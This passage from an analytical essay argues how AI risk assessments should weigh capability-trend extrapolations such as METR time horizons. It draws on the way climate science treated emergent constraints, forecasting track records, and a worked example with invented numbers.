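AI risk assessments should discount extrapolations in only some of the same ways. The climate assessments discounted emergent constraints by leaving them out of the main result, widening their uncertainty, and accepting them only for a narrower question. AI assessors have good reasons to widen the uncertainty on a capability trend and to limit the questions they use it to answer. Leaving the trend out is harder to defend, because there is much less other evidence about AI to replace it.

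Neither the WCRP reviewers nor the IPCC wrote about AI, so applying their treatment of emergent constraints to capability trends is an argument by analogy. Its strength depends on how similar the two kinds of evidence are.

### What capability trends share with emergent constraints

AI forecasts draw on fewer independent measurements than the number of published results suggests. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected public evidence on 62 AI systems and found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. He calculated that this was equivalent to having 1.85 equally large sources. Costa chose the systems and does not claim that the list is complete, so the exact share means little. But the METR results share tasks, test procedures and fitting methods, so an error in any of these would affect many results at once, as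 an error common to all climate models would.

Forecasters also choose benchmarks after seeing how models score on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that models' scores don't differ on a test that is far too hard or far too easy, so forecasters can draw a trend only from tests on which models happen to be improving. Climate researchers risk a similar selection effect when they search model output for strong correlations.

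Changing the test can also change the slope. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its tasks. One doubling on the old scale matched about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.39. At that rate, an eightfold increase on the old scale would be about a twelvefold increase on the new one for the same models.

The mechanism behind the trend is largely unverified. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's chart does not show how the gains came about. He thinks many recent gains came from tools around the model, such as code interpreters and automatic checks, rather than from larger models. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering.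 In climate science, most of the constraints based on subtropical clouds weakened when the differences between climate models came to depend more on Southern Ocean clouds. The AI trend has so far continued despite a change in mechanism, but nobody knows quite why, so nobody can say whether it will continue after the next change.

Without a mechanism, it is also hard to choose between curves. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that a plateau is a highly plausible alternative to continued exponential growth. Its curve has more parameters than METR's exponential, and both were tested only on the data used to fit them. Two such curves can both fit past data and still give very different forecasts for next year. METR's later results have shown no plateau, though they cannot rule out a later one.

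One possible mechanism, the use of AI in research, would itself make the trend steeper. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to it, with great uncertainty. If that is right, a line fitted to earlier years will give forecasts that are too low. But METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

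### What AI lacks, and what it has instead

The WCRP review depends on evidence from past climates for its upper limit on climate sensitivity. AI has no comparable evidence, because no earlier technology of this kind has developed fully and left a record of how far capabilities can go.

The other evidence on AI is thin and tends to arrive late. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one example, METR's "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an improvement costs the same whether people or AI agents make it. This is closer to the economics of research than a time horizon is. However, METR has tried it on only one project, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It based the cost of human work on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. Six AI models had horizons between zero and $3,300, and none was from the newest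 generation.

Even the link between computing power and time horizons depends on very few systems. Costa found only seven with both a public estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Most companies with closed models do not publish their training compute, and none of the 35 openly available models in his sample had a METR horizon.

AI forecasters have a great advantage because many of their predictions can be checked within months. The WCRP reviewers had no record of checked predictions and chose the width of their pooled curve by judgement. An AI forecaster can compare last year's predictions with this year's results and use the errors to decide how wide the curve should be.

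This works only for short-range questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. (Language models drafted most of this report from the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked and revised it.) They ask when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and no forecast of that has come due. A record of resolved forecasts is accumulating for shorter-range questions, such as next year's benchmark scores.

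### How forecasts have scored

Several well-known forecasts of benchmark results were much too low. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict the best score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the professional forecasters who took part expected 12.7%, and that many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50% that month.

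The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025. The median expert predicted that the top score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

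That one score is weak evidence of how large the underestimate was. A reader pointed out under the post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the 95% range for the model's true success rate is about 15% to 58%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* provides a clearer example. In April and May 2026, the institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

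The experts had in effect discounted the trend. AISI cites a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's data. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April would double twice, to about 6 hours, by the end of December. The median expert expected 1.2 doublings, and the next model on METR's chart accounted for nearly all of that smaller increase.

Other forecasters did better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a similar survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. So it would be a mistake to raise every forecast.

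Choosing different people may not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions about AI and other risks from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, even METR's team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

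These are all errors in people's judgement, which are separate from the errors of fitted trends. Trends have been both too low and too high. Two new models exceeded AISI's trend for cyber tasks, whereas an extrapolation based on METR's data greatly overestimated the research tasks that agents could complete at OpenAI and Google.

Revisions to the trends give a rough idea of how much error to allow for. AISI revised its doubling time for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7 months, or from 1.5 doublings a year to 2.6, a difference of about one doubling. METR's doubling times of 89 and 207 days imply 4.1 and 1.8 doublings a year. For a forecast one year ahead, an error of a whole doubling looks more realistic than the roughly 0.3 doublings that AISI's check of leaving out one model at a time would have given.

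### A time horizon one year ahead

Suppose the best model today has a time horizon of 16 hours, and an assessor wants to forecast the horizon a year from now. The fitted trend implies 3.0 ± 0.4 doublings. A second line of evidence, perhaps records of real work inside AI companies, implies 1.7 ± 0.8. (All these figures are invented.) If the two are independent, the assessor can weight each by one over the square of its error, as in the climate calculation:

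doublings = (6.25 × 3.0 + 1.56 × 1.7) / (6.25 + 1.56) = 2.74

Starting from 16 hours, 2.74 doublings give 107 hours. The combined error is 0.36 doublings, so the 5–95% range is 71 to 161 hours. If the assessor widens the trend's error from 0.4 to 1.0, the trend's weight falls from 6.25 to 1, less than that of the second line of evidence.

| Treatment of the trend | Median (hours) | 5–95% range (hours) | Chance of more than 80 hours | Chance of more than 160 hours |
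|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 0.4 | 107 | 71–161 | 88% | 5% |
| Error of 1.0 | 74 | 36–151 | 43% | 4% |
| Left out | 52 | 21–129 | 22% | 2% |

Widening the error lowers the median by almost a third but the upper limit by only 6%, because the range widens as its centre moves down towards the second line, and the two effects nearly cancel at the top. The WCRP constraints behaved in much the same way.

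The treatment of the trend greatly affects the chance of exceeding 80 hours, or two weeks of full-time work, but hardly affects the chance of exceeding 160 hours. Widening the error raises the chance of more than 200 hours from 0.6% to 1.1%. Someone who distrusts the trend therefore has reason to expect less progress, but not to ignore the high end of the range.

Discounting the trend gives more weight to the second line of evidence, which determines whether the estimate rises or falls. If that second line implied 4.0 ± 0.8 doublings, perhaps because AI was speeding up AI research, widening the trend's error would raise the median from 147 to 195 hours and the upper limit from 221 to 398.

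Both lines of evidence also start from the same 16 hours, which no one can measure precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66. If that is a 95% interval, it corresponds to an error of about 0.95 doublings. Adding an error of this size to the first row of the table would widen its range from 71–161 hours to 34–340. A second line of evidence about growth cannot reduce that error, because it multiplies the same starting value.

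### Which treatment suits AI

Leaving out the trend would largely decide the answer in this example, lowering the median from 107 hours to 52. Where there is no second line of evidence, leaving out the trend removes the whole forecast, and people may then plan as though today's models were the best they will face. AI assessors could usefully copy the WCRP review's practice of publishing the result with and without the disputed evidence. When METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol from benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it could have reported whether it would have reached the same verdict from the scores alone.

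Widening the uncertainty range suits AI better than it suited climate science, because assessors can use past errors to decide how much to widen it. METR did something similar when it estimated Anthropic's acceleration. The statistical range was 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, but Infobae reports that METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3 times. That is about a third wider on a logarithmic scale.

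The past errors have to come from forecasts of the same kind, because errors in predicting benchmark scores give little guidance on how wrong a forecast of cyberattacks or job losses might be. If the errors were mostly in one direction, the assessor should also move the centre of the forecast, because widening the range does not correct the bias.

Good evidence also supports narrowing the question. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin repeats several differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR had already acknowledged. A computer can score every METR task, agents do not have to deal with other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that requiring tasks to be scored mechanically favors clear-cut ones.

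Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, because OpenAI's records of real research tasks also show rapid improvement. But success rates in those records are much lower than the benchmark would suggest. Assessors can apply the IPCC's rule for low clouds here by accepting the trend as evidence about well-specified software tasks and asking for separate evidence about research or the economy.

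Benchmark tasks resemble the real threat more closely in cybersecurity than in other fields, because a computer can check whether an attack has worked and an attacker can often easily try again. A trend in benchmark results therefore deserves more weight there, much as the IPCC relied more on recent warming to estimate the transient climate response (TCR) than to estimate equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS).

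### Proposals that borrow from the IPCC

Some AI researchers already take the IPCC as a model, though more for how it reaches agreement than for how it weighs particular kinds of evidence. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) wants the leading AI research conference to build consensus on questions such as which evaluations governments should trust. He would borrow the IPCC's standard terms for probability, its external reviews and its openness about dissent. He suggests starting with a working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after.

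Bommasani also passes on the criticism that the IPCC's reports may play down extreme possibilities because they seek consensus, and experts agree most easily on expected outcomes with numbers attached. The problem would be worse for AI, where experts disagree most about extreme risks. In the example above, a panel might agree on a median of 74 hours and never mention the 151.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's work as policy-relevant but not prescriptive, which is how the IPCC describes its own. The report's summary cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If this continues, the panel writes, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

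The summary gives no probability that this condition will hold. In the example, doubling times of four and seven months produce 3.0 and 1.7 doublings in a year, reaching 128 and 52 hours. The panel could turn its conditional statement into a forecast with a stated range, which later assessments could score. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

Sarma and colleagues ask for something closer to the WCRP review's tests. They want independent groups to examine influential AI forecasts as critically as researchers examine climate models, by challenging the main assumptions, publishing sensitivity analyses and comparing predictions with outcomes. They also advise governments to prepare for a range of scenarios and to decide in advance which events should prompt a reassessment, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own.

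### How much evidence should a decision require?

The right discount also depends on what a government or company will do with the forecast. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before they justify "highly committal policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard delays action and can stop governments from obtaining the evidence they need.

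Casper and colleagues distinguish between rules that limit what developers may do with AI and rules about how they do it. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt rules that require developers to register models, assess risks or report incidents, because such rules produce evidence. They cite the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which used calls for more research to delay regulation. They point out that companies have an incentive not to document dangers, since the documents can be used against them in court.

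Bommasani and his co-authors want strong evidence before governments make heavy commitments, but most of what Casper and colleagues propose commits governments to little, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. They differ more about what should happen until that evidence exists. Casper and colleagues consider the research milestones in the 2024 article so vague that others could use similar arguments to delay action. Their case is strongest for registration, which costs little. Independent risk assessments of every frontier model would cost more, although several large developers have already promised some form of testing.

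In the invented forecast, the effect of the discount depends on the standard of evidence. Suppose a rule requires a company to prepare stronger safeguards once the chance of a horizon above 80 hours within a year exceeds 10%. The rule then applies in every row of the table, even when the assessor leaves out the trend. If the threshold is 50% instead, the rule applies with a trend error of 0.4 but not with an error of 1.0, so whether the company has to act depends on which error the assessor chooses.

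A 10% threshold has a drawback too, because about nine in ten of the cases just above it will be false alarms if the forecasts are well calibrated. The rule is worthwhile in those cases only if the burden of preparing is less than a tenth of the harm it would prevent.
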